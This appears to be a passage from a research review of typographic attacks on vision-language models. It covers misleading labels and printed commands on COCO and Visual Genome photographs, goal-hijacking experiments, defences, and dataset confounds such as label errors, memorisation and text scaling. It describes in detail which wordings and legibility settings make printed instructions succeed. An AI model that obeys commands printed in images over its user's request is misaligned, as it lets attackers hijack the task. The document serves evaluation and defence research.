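The totals for the large version seem to include a fifth task, arithmetic, that is missing from the table. The earlier version of the paper also tested arithmetic, with both the problem and a wrong answer printed in the image, and included it in the average. For the large version's totals to be correct, LLaVA-1.5 would need to have scored about 41% on clean images and 16% on attacked ones in the fifth task, and InstructBLIP about 31% and 11%. In the earlier version, LLaVA-1.5 scored a similar 38.0% and 9.4% on arithmetic, and InstructBLIP scored 29.0% and 11.2%.

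| Large version | Clean, paper's total | Clean, average of four tasks | Attacked, paper's total | Attacked, average of four tasks | Gap, paper's total | Gap, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.3 | 92.6 | 49.9 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.7 | 86.8 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA-1.5. On the small version of the test, its average gap is 15 points smaller. On the large version, the difference is less than 4 points, mainly because InstructBLIP does much worse at counting there. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which images and questions the test contains.

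### Why the tasks are hard to compare

LLaVA-1.5 was most easily misled about objects and least easily about colours on both versions. Its high clean accuracy on objects does not explain this, because objects also had the largest relative drop in accuracy on the small version, at 64%, compared with 48% for reasoning, 46% for counting and 34% for colours.

However, each task has its own images, questions and attack words. The printed object name is another ImageNet category and can be absurd, as in one published example that prints "tape player" on a picture of a stingray. The wrong answers in the reasoning task come from A-OKVQA's options, which are meant to be plausible. The letters also stand out more against some backgrounds than others. Any of these differences could make one task look harder than another.

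The counting results show how much the images and questions can matter. With the large version, which adds TallyQA but keeps the same task and style of letters, LLaVA-1.5's gap shrank from 34.4 to 26.5 points while InstructBLIP's grew from 25.8 to 46.3. On the reasoning questions, which come from A-OKVQA in both versions, neither model's gap changed by more than 3 points.

TypoD takes each task from a different source, so its results show that every task is vulnerable but not which is most vulnerable. A fairer comparison would ask about objects, colours, numbers and everyday knowledge using the same photographs, with printed text of the same size and contrast. COCO and Visual Genome have enough labels for much of this.

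### Other models on the same questions

Cheng and colleagues tested three other models on the small version. The average gap was 32.8 points for LLaVA-1.6 with a 13-billion-parameter language model, 16.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 with a 34-billion-parameter one, and 5.5 points for MiniGPT4-v2.

The paper attributes the smaller gaps to more powerful models. That could explain the difference between the two LLaVA-1.6 models, which have the same vision encoder, but it doesn't explain why MiniGPT4-v2 did best. Its language model has only 7 billion parameters, and its clean accuracy, 87.6%, is almost the same as LLaVA-1.5's. MiniGPT4-v2 may be harder to mislead simply because it reads text in images less well.

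The wording of the question also affected the gap. When Cheng and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to describe the picture in detail and not to be affected by printed text, its gap fell to 13.9 points.

Cao and colleagues repeated the test on the small version with the text in the centre of the image, as a comparison for SceneTAP. They also tried 500 open questions from VQAv2, with wrong answers suggested by ChatGPT. The table shows the accuracy gaps in percentage points, calculated from their error rates. It leaves out MiniGPT-v2 because its results appear to contain a copying error. The repeated figures fit 380 images but not 195, so the colour results are probably wrong.

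| Questions | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, two options | 6.2 | 42.6 | 27.0 |
| Colours, two options | 7.7 | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Counting, two options | 4.5 | 29.7 | 18.4 |
| Reasoning on COCO photographs, two options | 19.3 | 33.2 | 24.3 |
| VQAv2 on COCO photographs, open answers | 4.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |

The effect on LLaVA-1.5 is weaker here than in the original test, with a gap of 42.6 points instead of 62.2 on objects and 8.7 instead of 30.0 on colours. Cao and colleagues may have used different lettering or a different size of LLaVA-1.5, so the two tests are not exact repeats. InstructBLIP's results are closer, and its gap on reasoning is almost the same in both tests.

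GPT-4o was hard to mislead about objects, colours and numbers, but it lost 19.3 points on the COCO reasoning questions. An average over TypoD's four tasks would understate the drop on its COCO photographs. The questions may explain this drop better than the photographs do, because everyday knowledge is often less certain than the name of an object in plain view, and the wrong options are more plausible.

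On VQAv2, whose photographs also come from COCO, printing a wrong answer in the centre lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, compared with 19 to 33 points on the A-OKVQA questions. The two-option format, which lists the attack word among the answers, may explain much of this difference. However, the questions and attack words also differ, so the effect of the format cannot be isolated.

Text in the image can still mislead models on open questions. When SceneTAP chose the wrong answer and worked it into the scene, GPT-4o's error rate on the VQAv2 questions rose from 35.6% to 52.4%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 27.4% to 55.4%. A small effect from plain text in the centre is therefore a poor guide to how the model would handle a better-designed attack on the same photographs.

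### Printing words on every object

TypoD has one question for each photograph. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) used COCO for object detection, in which a model must find and name all the objects in a picture. They printed text inside the box around each labelled object, which would put seven or eight pieces of text on a typical COCO photograph.

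The model was RegionCLIP, which matches parts of an image to category names the way CLIP matches whole images to texts. In one example, it labelled a car that had text on it as a handbag.

Azuma and Matsui measured performance with AP50, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many objects a model finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if it has the right category and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

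| Boxes given to RegionCLIP | Without text | With text | With text and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's own boxes | 65.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| Boxes proposed by software | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

When RegionCLIP is given COCO's own boxes, it only has to name the objects, so the drop from 65.5 to 25.0 cannot come from failing to locate them. When software proposed the boxes, the score started much lower but fell by about the same proportion, 63% compared with 62% for COCO's boxes.

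Azuma and Matsui also tested LVIS, which labels COCO photographs with a much longer list of categories. With the correct boxes supplied, the score fell from 50.2 to 31.9. This score is an average over several overlap thresholds, so it is not directly comparable with AP50.

The test had no version with irrelevant text, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from letters covering the objects. This is a serious concern in COCO, where many objects are small and a word can fill much of the box. The defence provides some indirect evidence that covering wasn't the only cause. Azuma and Matsui trained a token, in effect an invented word, and put it before each category name. This raised the score with printed text from 25.0 to 41.0, even though the image and RegionCLIP's image encoder stayed the same.

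At least part of the original loss seems to come from RegionCLIP reading the printed words. If the letters had only hidden the objects, changing the category names should not have helped as much as it did. The token also did not improve the model much in general, since the score without printed text rose only from 65.5 to 65.6. The remaining loss could come from words that still mislead the model, covered objects, or both.

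### Results for newer models

No one seems to have published results for TypoD's plain overlays on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested their defence on 1,572 SceneTAP images in 2026. The small version of TypoD is the same size, so these are probably the same pictures and questions, with SceneTAP's text in place of the plain overlays.

| Model | Accuracy under attack, percent | With Lu and colleagues' defence, percent |
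|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.9 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 72.3 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.8 | 92.4 |

For comparison, Cao and colleagues' SceneTAP results average about 54% for LLaVA-1.5 and 80% for GPT-4o when each image has equal weight. The newer models in the table did better than LLaVA-1.5, although InternVL3.5 was only about 5 points ahead.

Lu and colleagues do not separately report accuracy on these photographs without the misleading text, so the drop in accuracy can't be calculated. The defence, which replaces suspicious text with irrelevant words, raised accuracy by 28 points for InternVL3.5 and about 6 points for GPT-4.1-mini. These gains are a rough measure of the harm, because the defence may miss some misleading text and editing the image may change answers for other reasons.

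Lu and colleagues also tested two contrastive models: OpenAI's CLIP and a model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Subtracting the improvements due to the defences gives accuracies under attack of 44.0% for CLIP and 40.5% for the OpenCLIP model. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, while all four generative models scored above 50%. However, some questions require everyday knowledge, and CLIP may have struggled with them even without the added text.

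These scores cover all four tasks together, and only about a third of the images come from COCO. If the newer models resemble GPT-4o, their accuracy on the COCO part could be well below their overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues' test includes some COCO photographs but has no version without text. *SCAM* (2025) reports an average loss of 26 points for 99 models, but that figure comes from photographs taken for that test, not from COCO. To measure progress since 2024, someone would need to run newer models on TypoD's original overlays and clean images and publish the results for each task.

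## What changes when the printed text is an instruction?

The word "dog" printed on a photograph of a cat competes with the image as evidence of what the photograph shows, while a printed command competes with the user's instruction. The command works only if the model reads it, treats it as an instruction and drops the user's task. A label can mislead even a model that never follows printed commands, because it only has to make one answer seem more likely.

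### Reading a command and carrying it out

Models often read a printed instruction without following it. In a small trial in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model could read the instructions on a photograph of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed them. *Cure or Poison?* printed the user's question on images, including COCO photographs, and left the typed prompt empty, so the printed text did not conflict with the user's request. Qwen2.5-VL answered the question. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP could read it, but they tended to describe the picture until the researchers typed a request to answer the question in the image.

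*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps separately, using images of document pages instead of photographs. The researchers asked models to copy out a command hidden in the document's text and to identify what it called for. In a separate run, they asked models an ordinary question about the document. The table shows results for page images, in percent.

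| Model | What the command called for | Copied correctly | Identified correctly | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Add a line to the answer | 91.1 | 91.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Replace the answer | 95.6 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Add a line to the answer | 51.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Replace the answer | 36.6 | 85.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Add a line to the answer | 66.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
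| Qwen3-VL-8B | Replace the answer | 75.6 | 48.9 | 76.7 |

Gemini identified almost every command to replace the answer and carried out none of them. Qwen carried out most of these commands but identified fewer than half. This doesn't prove that Qwen misunderstood the rest, because a model also fails the identification check if it miscopies the phrase in the command or obeys the command instead of doing the check.

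In another experiment, the user either prohibited or permitted following the commands in the document. Gemini mostly ignored commands to add a line or reformat the answer when they were prohibited. It carried out every one on the same page images when they were permitted, so it could evidently read the commands it had ignored.

### Commands on COCO photographs

The most direct test on COCO photographs, published in 2025, used only GPT-4-turbo and only the task of describing the picture. The researchers printed a command on each photograph and counted a success when the model gave the output the command called for. They tried twelve wordings, and when the text was plainly visible, success rates ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the wording.

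When the researchers made the text harder to see, success fell, and the best combination of wording and appearance reached 64%. With the same wording but less contrast between the letters and the background, the rate dropped to 52% and then to 18%. The text that blended in most never succeeded on more than 10% of photographs, but the model often failed to detect it, so, as with faint labels, the low success rate is poor evidence of resistance. The 64% is the best result from many settings, so the same setting might do somewhat worse on new photographs.

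Both the wording of the command and its legibility affected how often it succeeded. Three versions printed in identical lettering succeeded on 35%, 41% and 64% of photographs.

Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a printed task can distract a model even when it isn't hidden. For *MM-IFEval-Pro*, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, they printed tasks, such as translating a sentence, on plain backgrounds and asked the model to copy out the text. A reply passed if it differed from the printed text by less than about a tenth of its length. A model could therefore fail either by translating the sentence or by reading it badly.

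Adding the items with printed tasks to the rest of the benchmark lowered MiMo-VL-7B's overall score from 71.4% to 64.7% but raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's from 73.4% to 76.8%. MiniCPM must therefore have done better on these items than on the others. The overall scores combine different kinds of question, so they do not show how often either model obeyed the printed task.

### A rival task above the photograph

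In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 500 cases, each with two competing tasks about the same photograph. They typed one task as the user's request and printed the other in a white margin above the photograph, along with a command to do only the printed task. They call replacing the user's task with the attacker's "goal hijacking."

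The photographs almost certainly come from Visual Genome. Kimura and colleagues took them from LRV-Instruction, a dataset that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built mainly on Visual Genome and described in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*. LRV-Instruction also has some charts and news images, but Kimura and colleagues describe their images as scenes, with an average of 19 tasks each.

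GPT-4 wrote the LRV-Instruction tasks from Visual Genome's written descriptions and bounding-box coordinates, without seeing the photographs. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate for the image, so a few of the tasks in the hijacking test may not fit their photographs.

GPT-4 first judged whether each reply addressed only the user's task, only the printed task, both or neither. GPT-4V then judged whether the response to the printed task was correct. A reply counted as a success only if it addressed the printed task alone and did so correctly. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

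| Model | Replies to the printed task only, out of 500 | Correct replies among these | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85 | 79 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 47 | 33 | 6.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 9 | 1.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 17 | 7 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

The smallest rates are too uncertain to rank the models. One of the researchers checked 100 replies from each model and agreed with GPT-4's choice of category 88% of the time on average. The 12% disagreement rate is far larger than the share of replies in which the three weakest models did only the printed task. Agreement on whether a reply was correct was only 69%, based on 20 replies per model.

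Kimura and colleagues argue that an attack succeeds only if the model is good at both reading text in images and following instructions. They measured reading on 500 questions from another dataset, with text about as long as their printed commands, and found a correlation of 0.861 between reading accuracy and attack success rate. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The models that read more accurately were also the newer commercial systems, which differ from the others in many other ways.

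The evidence about instruction-following is less direct. When Kimura and colleagues typed the same commands instead of printing them, the models switched to the attacker's task more often. GPT-4V could read the printed versions well, so poor reading doesn't explain why it obeyed them less. Leaving out the command to ignore the user's task made GPT-4V and Gemini only slightly less likely to switch, so printing the attacker's task was apparently enough to cause many of their failures.

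Kimura and colleagues also told GPT-4V, in its system prompt, to ignore instructions in the image and answer only the user. The attack's success rate fell from 15.8% (79 cases) to 1.8% (9 cases).

### Why one test found 73% and another 16%

Even the least effective visible wording in the COCO test succeeded against GPT-4-turbo more than four times as often as the attack on GPT-4V did, although the two models are closely related. The requirement that GPT-4V answer the printed task correctly explains little of this difference, since it disqualified only 6 of 85 replies. Excluding replies that addressed both tasks may have mattered more.

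The strength of the competing request is another possible explanation. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gave six models harmless instructions, such as to write in French or in German. The models followed an instruction almost every time when it appeared alone, whether it was typed or in an image. When a typed instruction contradicted one in the image, they followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often.

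The figure of 300 is imprecise because each model answered only 420 conflicting queries, and a ratio that high means only about one reply followed the image. But all six models favored typed text, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to instruction training that relies mostly on typed examples.

A model may be more likely to stick to the user's task when the user types a specific question than when the user asks for a general description. If so, captioning tests would make printed commands look unusually effective. Kimura and colleagues' data could provide a small check, because 36 of their 500 original tasks were captioning, but they do not publish success rates by task.

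### What the photograph tests leave out

One model's result is a weak guide to how others would behave. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested six models with commands to replace the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B carried out 78% of the commands in page images, while none of the other five carried out more than 1.1%. Their system prompt warned the models that the document was untrusted. An ordinary user asking for a caption gives no such warning, so the low rates may not hold for photographs.

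The most successful commands in the photograph tests were also easy for a person to notice. Text in a white margin looks added to the picture, and a viewer who sees it may distrust the model's answer. The tests do not show how models respond to a command on a shop sign or a T-shirt, where writing is normal. SceneTAP placed text on such surfaces, but it used wrong answers rather than commands.

The COCO test covers only captioning, which has no single correct response. A user who asks for a caption and gets an unrelated phrase will probably notice. If printed text told the model to give a false count of the people in a photograph, the error could go unnoticed and do more damage, even if the model obeyed such an instruction less often. Both failures count equally toward the success rate.

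Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, come closer to measuring consequences. They tested seven models as agents that plan household actions or image edits. An attack succeeded if the resulting plan scored as more similar, in structure and meaning, to the attacker's goal than to the user's request. This measure still counts a small unwanted edit and a dangerous household action equally. Although the models read text well, they often made little use of printed signs in their plans, less than 10% by the researchers' estimate.

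### Success rates and accuracy gaps

With a label overlay, following the attack word and failing the user's question are the same event. If the picture shows a cat and the model answers with the printed word "dog", it has done both. With an instruction overlay, one can happen without the other. Suppose a model gives the following replies to 100 photographs with a printed command. The figures are invented, and every response to the printed task is correct.

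| What the reply addresses | Replies | Success under Kimura and colleagues' definition? | User's task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's task | 60 | no | yes |
| Only the printed task | 16 | yes | no |
| Both | 10 | no | yes |
| Neither | 14 | no | no |

The success rate is 16%, but the model obeyed the command in 26 replies and left the user's task undone in 30. If it had also left the task undone on 5 of the clean images, the overlay would have reduced task completion by 25 percentage points. This drop is the closest equivalent of an accuracy gap, and it can't be calculated from the success rate alone.

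A model may call a cat a dog without any added text, but it would hardly ever produce an attacker's chosen phrase by accident, so the success rate for a command to output that phrase starts near zero. The accuracy gap is limited by the model's accuracy on clean images, so a model that gets 70% of them right can lose at most 70 percentage points.

Label overlays lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TypoD's COCO photographs by 42.6 points, while the printed commands succeeded in only 0.6% of Kimura and colleagues' cases. Comparing these figures directly would be misleading because the commands were much longer than a one-word label, LLaVA-1.5 reads long text poorly, and the label test listed the attack word among the possible answers.

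A fair comparison would use the same photographs, questions and answer options for both kinds of overlay. One version of a cat photograph could carry the word "dog", a second an order to answer "dog", and a third a neutral sentence of the same length as the order that contains "dog". Each version would produce an accuracy gap, and any extra loss from the order compared with the neutral sentence would measure the effect of phrasing the text as a command. Liu, Xu and colleagues ran a similar control on documents with Qwen3-VL-8B. When neutral descriptions containing the same marker text replaced commands to add a line or reformat the answer, the model made neither change.

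## What do the COCO and Visual Genome photographs themselves do to the scores?

An overlay test scores a clean and an attacked version of the same photograph, so some faults in the photographs and their labels cancel out. If a fault lowers the measured clean accuracy by u points and the measured attacked accuracy by v points, the measured accuracy gap is too large by v − u points. A fault that lowers both accuracies equally makes both wrong but doesn't change the gap, so the main concern is faults that affect the two versions differently.

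### Attack words that are true of the picture

A researcher might print "chair" on a photograph of a tennis match because COCO lists no chair there. If there are chairs behind the player, a model that answers "chair" may be right, but the test counts its answer as an error caused by the printed text.

POPE, a popular test of whether models claim to see absent objects, gives an idea of how often this happens. It consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs, and its answer key comes from COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check those answers. The table shows their findings, in percent, for objects that COCO's labels implied were absent.

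| How POPE chose the absent object | Actually in the picture | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Among the most common objects in the dataset | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Among objects that often appear with those in the picture | 2.2 | 7.3 |

COCO's annotators missed people behind glass and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. The unclear cases mostly depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

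A photograph lacks about 76 of COCO's 80 categories, so even 0.3% of them is roughly one missed category in every four or five photographs. With 3.5 labelled categories per photograph, the workers would have missed about 6% of the categories present, whereas Lin and colleagues estimated 1% or less. The 0.3% comes from only four or five cases, though, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

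A test that picks wrong objects at random should have very few attack words that are true of the photograph. Stronger attacks, such as SceneTAP, use words that suit the scene. These attacks are more like the last row of the table, so their words need more careful checking.

Suppose 4% of the attack words are true of their pictures. In the invented example from earlier, a model got 950 of 1,000 clean photographs and 600 attacked ones right, a gap of 35 points. If it gave the attack word on all 40 faulty items, but only when the word was printed, those 40 answers should count as correct, which raises the attacked score to 640 and reduces the gap to 31 points. If it had also given that word on 10 of the 40 clean photographs, the clean score would rise to 960 and the gap would be 32 points. This fault can therefore add at most 4 points to the gap.

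Wrong labels for objects that are supposedly present have the opposite effect and make the measured gap smaller. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of these labels were wrong, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and another 13.8% were unclear. If a model rejects a wrong label on the clean photograph, it is already marked incorrect, so adding the text can't lower its score. If 9.3% of the items were like this, a true gap of 35 points would be measured as about 32. The rate is probably lower in tests that ask about the main object in a picture, which is harder to mislabel than something small.

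These label errors hardly matter for a gap of 40 points. They matter much more for a model like GPT-4o, which lost only 4.2 points to plain text on the VQAv2 photographs. *DASH* (2025) found the same problem in POPE, where current models produce few false sightings and many of those are due to wrong labels. Label errors can also change which model scores best. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE's labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models on the main score, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

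Having two people compare every attack word with its photograph would fix this problem. At ten seconds per judgement, this takes under three hours for 500 photographs and about 110 hours for 20,000. Dropping the unclear cases, as Neuhaus and Hein did, also makes the test slightly easier, because it removes more of the plausible words than of the random ones.

### Writing already in the scene

Many clean images contain text before anyone adds an overlay. For *COCO-Text*, Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers mark the text in 63,686 COCO photographs. Half of the photographs contained text, and those had an average of 5.5 pieces each. About 60% of all the text was legible.

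These counts are too low. When Veit and colleagues searched 1,000 of the photographs themselves, they found that the workers had caught 84% of the legible text and 39% of the illegible text. According to *Text Detection and Recognition in the Wild* (2020), a second version of the labels has 239,506 pieces of text in the same photographs, up from 173,589 in the first.

Text already in a photograph could widen or narrow the gap between clean and attacked scores. A shop sign may help the model answer the clean question, and an overlay that covers the sign would widen the gap by removing that help. On a street full of signs, the attack word may affect the model less because it is one piece of text among many, which would narrow the gap. Traffic and sports scenes almost always contain text, while animal scenes rarely do. If a model is misled less often by "car" printed on a bus than by "dog" printed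 on a cat, the signs around the bus may be part of the reason.

The "images containing texts" that Cheng and colleagues tested were printed arithmetic problems, not scenes with writing in them. LLaVA-1.5 got 43.9% of the problems right when the letters were 3 pixels high and 13.8% when they were 15 pixels high. A model has to read the image to solve a printed sum, and the wrong number looks like part of the same exercise. So other text in an image does not protect a model when the task depends on reading, but this test does not show whether an unrelated street sign weakens an attack word.

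Researchers could use the COCO-Text labels to compare the gap on photographs with and without writing. The labels are free, but the comparison needs many photographs. With 500 photographs like those in the invented example, half of them with text, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 9 points. With 5,000, it would be about 3 points. COCO-Text also covers only about half as many photographs as COCO's captioned files, so researchers would need text-detection software or more workers to label the rest.

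### Photographs the model has seen before

Developers have trained many vision-language models on the photographs that overlay tests use. LLaVA-1.5 is the best-documented case because its developers published the list of images they used for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. *MindVLM* (2026), a study of image captioning guided by recordings of brain activity, found that 17.8% of 73,000 COCO photographs were on that list. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP, may have been trained on more of them, but OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training images.

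Less is known about what other models were trained on. Cheng and colleagues note that InstructBLIP was tuned on 26 public datasets, and some of these probably contain COCO photographs because COCO is such a common source. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data. *Vision Language Transformers* (2023), a survey of earlier models, reports that essentially all the models trained on public data used Visual Genome. Most developers left out some COCO photographs to avoid training on test material, but using Visual Genome could have reintroduced some of them.

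Memorization could shrink or widen the accuracy gap between clean images and those with misleading text. A model that has memorized the answer to a question about a particular photograph will do better on the clean image. If the model can still retrieve that answer when the text is added, it also resists the attack word, and the gap shrinks. If the added text makes the photograph unfamiliar, the model keeps its advantage only on the clean image, and the gap grows.

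Suppose a model would score 80% on clean images and 50% on attacked ones without any memorised answers. It then memorises the answers for a random 10% of the photographs, and a share r of these memories survives the overlay. Clean accuracy rises to 82%, attacked accuracy becomes 50 + 5r percent, and

accuracy gap = 32 − 5r points.

The gap is 27 points if every memory survives and 32 if none does, compared with 30 for the model that memorised nothing.

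Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on memorised answers in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They deliberately trained models on test questions, then used an image generator to change each picture so that a different option became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after one round of a light form of fine-tuning on the test questions.

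| Model | Original pictures, before | Original pictures, after | Changed pictures, before | Changed pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.8 | 52.5 | 69.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.0 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |

The models in Park and colleagues' test did worse on the changed pictures after training, presumably because they often kept giving the old answer, which was now wrong. Models therefore seem to retain some memorised answers even when the image changes considerably. In an overlay test the old answer is still right, so memorised answers would make a model look more robust than it is.

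In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to ordinary practice than training on the exact test questions. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 without COCO's caption training data and compared it with a version trained on that data. Both had to fill in a missing word in captions of COCO validation photographs. The version trained with the captions got about 38.1% right and the other 32.5%. When they reworded the test captions by translating them into Chinese and back, the first version's advantage fell from 5.6 points to 3.0. About half of the advantage apparently came from knowing how COCO captions are worded, which would be little help in deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.

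*MindVLM* found no advantage from having test photographs in the tuning data. LLaVA-1.5's tuning data included 232 of the paper's 1,000 test photographs, and both models compared in the paper wrote worse captions for those 232 than for the rest. This is weak evidence against memorisation because the 232 photographs may be harder to describe.

These studies suggest that overlap matters little when a model has only seen a photograph, but could matter a lot when it has learned the answer to the test question. None of them added misleading text to the photographs, so the effect of overlap on the gap is an inference.

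A researcher can check which test photographs are in a model's training list and report the gap separately for those that are and those that aren't. This takes very little work but is possible only for models with public lists. Retraining a model without COCO, as Song and colleagues did, gives a cleaner comparison but takes more compute.

Asking the questions without the photographs is an easy way to check whether a model can guess or remember the answers from the wording alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions from 21 public test sets. Six open models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the picture and 5% to 9% without it. A low score without the picture is reassuring but doesn't rule out memorisation. Park and colleagues trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 on the test questions three times, and its score without the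 pictures fell from 19.4% to 8.7%.

### The same photograph in two tests

An unusually easy or confusing photograph that appears in both a COCO test and a Visual Genome test affects both results, so the tests are not independent. This overlap does not raise or lower the gap.

Small random samples from the two datasets overlap very little. About 51,000 photographs are in both Visual Genome and COCO's captioned files. If one team draws 1,000 photographs at random from the captioned files and another draws 1,000 at random from Visual Genome, they can expect to share about four. With 20,000 each, they can expect to share about 1,500. The overlap could be much larger if both teams select for the same things, such as cluttered scenes with several objects.

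Reusing photographs is a bigger concern within a single test that combines several question sets. In the large version of TypoD, for example, one photograph could supply a colour question, a counting question and a reasoning question. If each photograph has two questions and the changes in their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 22% wider than for the same number of questions on separate photographs.

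Singla and colleagues removed duplicates by giving each image a perceptual hash, a short code computed from its appearance, so that resized copies of a photograph get similar codes. Overlaid text changes an image's appearance, so researchers should compute the codes from the clean images. Hashing takes little computing, but if the matching threshold is too loose, it may also remove separate photographs of similar scenes. Researchers could instead keep the duplicates and estimate the margin of error by resampling whole photographs, keeping each photograph's questions from all the question sets together.

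### Letters that shrink with the photograph

TypoD's letters are 15 pixels high, but the model may see them much smaller. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, so a photograph 640 pixels wide has to shrink to about half its size. The letters shrink with it:

15 × 336 / 640 ≈ 7.9 pixels.

The encoder divides the image into 14-pixel squares, so a letter then fills only about half the height of one square. The next table gives the final height of a 15-pixel letter for photographs of different widths and two encoder sizes.

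| Width of the photograph | Encoder input 336 pixels wide | Encoder input 224 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 500 pixels, Visual Genome's average | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| 640 pixels | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,280 pixels, Visual Genome's maximum | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Text of a fixed size is therefore a weaker attack on a larger photograph or on a model with a coarser encoder. A coarser encoder may have weakened the attack on InstructBLIP in TypoD. Cheng and colleagues list its encoder as an ordinary CLIP-L, which usually takes images 224 pixels wide. Letters would then have to be 1.5 times as high for InstructBLIP as for LLaVA-1.5 to reach the same size inside the model. On the COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy dropped sharply between 6 and 9 pixels, so InstructBLIP's should drop between 9 and 13.5 pixels, and it did drop between 9 and 12.

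Cheng and colleagues do not give the size of the images they printed on. They may have used fairly small copies, because 9-pixel letters lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the COCO photographs by more than 31 points. On an image 640 pixels wide, those letters would have shrunk to less than 5 pixels, which is barely legible.

The simplest fix is to set the height of the letters as a fraction of the photograph's size. A letter on a photograph 640 pixels wide must be about 29 pixels high to end up 15 pixels high in LLaVA-1.5's input. Larger letters cover more of the scene, though, which makes it more important to also test a version with irrelevant text. Researchers can also check whether each model could read the printed word by asking the model to copy it out, which takes one extra question per image.

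### What people photographed for Flickr

Visual Genome's photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, according to *YFCC100M* (2015). They show everyday scenes such as streets, meals, pets and sports. COCO has a laptop category, but neither collection was designed to cover screens, documents or workplaces. Any phone or web page in Visual Genome is more than a decade old. Nearly all the legible writing that Veit and colleagues found in COCO was in English or another language with the same alphabet.

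People often give current models screenshots, forms and receipts, where the text is the main content. A false word may mislead a model more on a form, because forms are meant to be read, or the model may handle conflicting text better there because it has had more training on such images. The drop in scores on photographs doesn't show which is true, so it could understate or overstate the drop on documents.

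Adding other kinds of images means giving up some of the existing labels. Singla and colleagues gathered 540 images from their 21 sources, including charts and pictures chosen for reading tasks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions and answers. Human reviewers corrected 12% to 22% of the answers when the model had worked from an existing question, and 43% when it had only the image. Two or three people had to judge each answer.

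### Why researchers keep using them

People have already done much of that sort of checking for COCO and Visual Genome. Crowd workers spent more than 1,500 hours on COCO-Text, about 85 seconds per photograph, and anyone can now use their annotations to sort test images by the writing they contain. A researcher can also use the object labels to choose wrong answers for thousands of photographs in minutes, though some may then need checking.

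The large number of photographs also makes small effects detectable. With answers like those in the invented example, the margin of error on the gap is about 10 points for 100 photographs, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. A team that takes its own photographs will struggle to reach 10,000. Software can also print a false, a true and an irrelevant word on copies of the same photograph without changing the lighting or camera angle, which is hard to do with paper signs in a real room.

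Because the files are public, another team can rebuild a test from a list of photographs, words and lettering settings, or correct it. POPE's photographs and questions were public, so Neuhaus and Hein could recheck its labels and score 17 models on both the old and the new ones. Researchers could do the same for an overlay test, without rerunning the models, if its authors published each attack word and each model's answers.

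## What can image sets made by the researchers show, and where do they fall short?

Text that software adds to a COCO photograph lies flat on the picture, without shadows or camera blur. A word on a real sticky note can curl with the paper, catch the light or turn partly away from the lens. Some researchers therefore write misleading words on paper, place the paper on or beside real objects and photograph the result. These photographs are also new, so no model can have learned the answers in training before publication.

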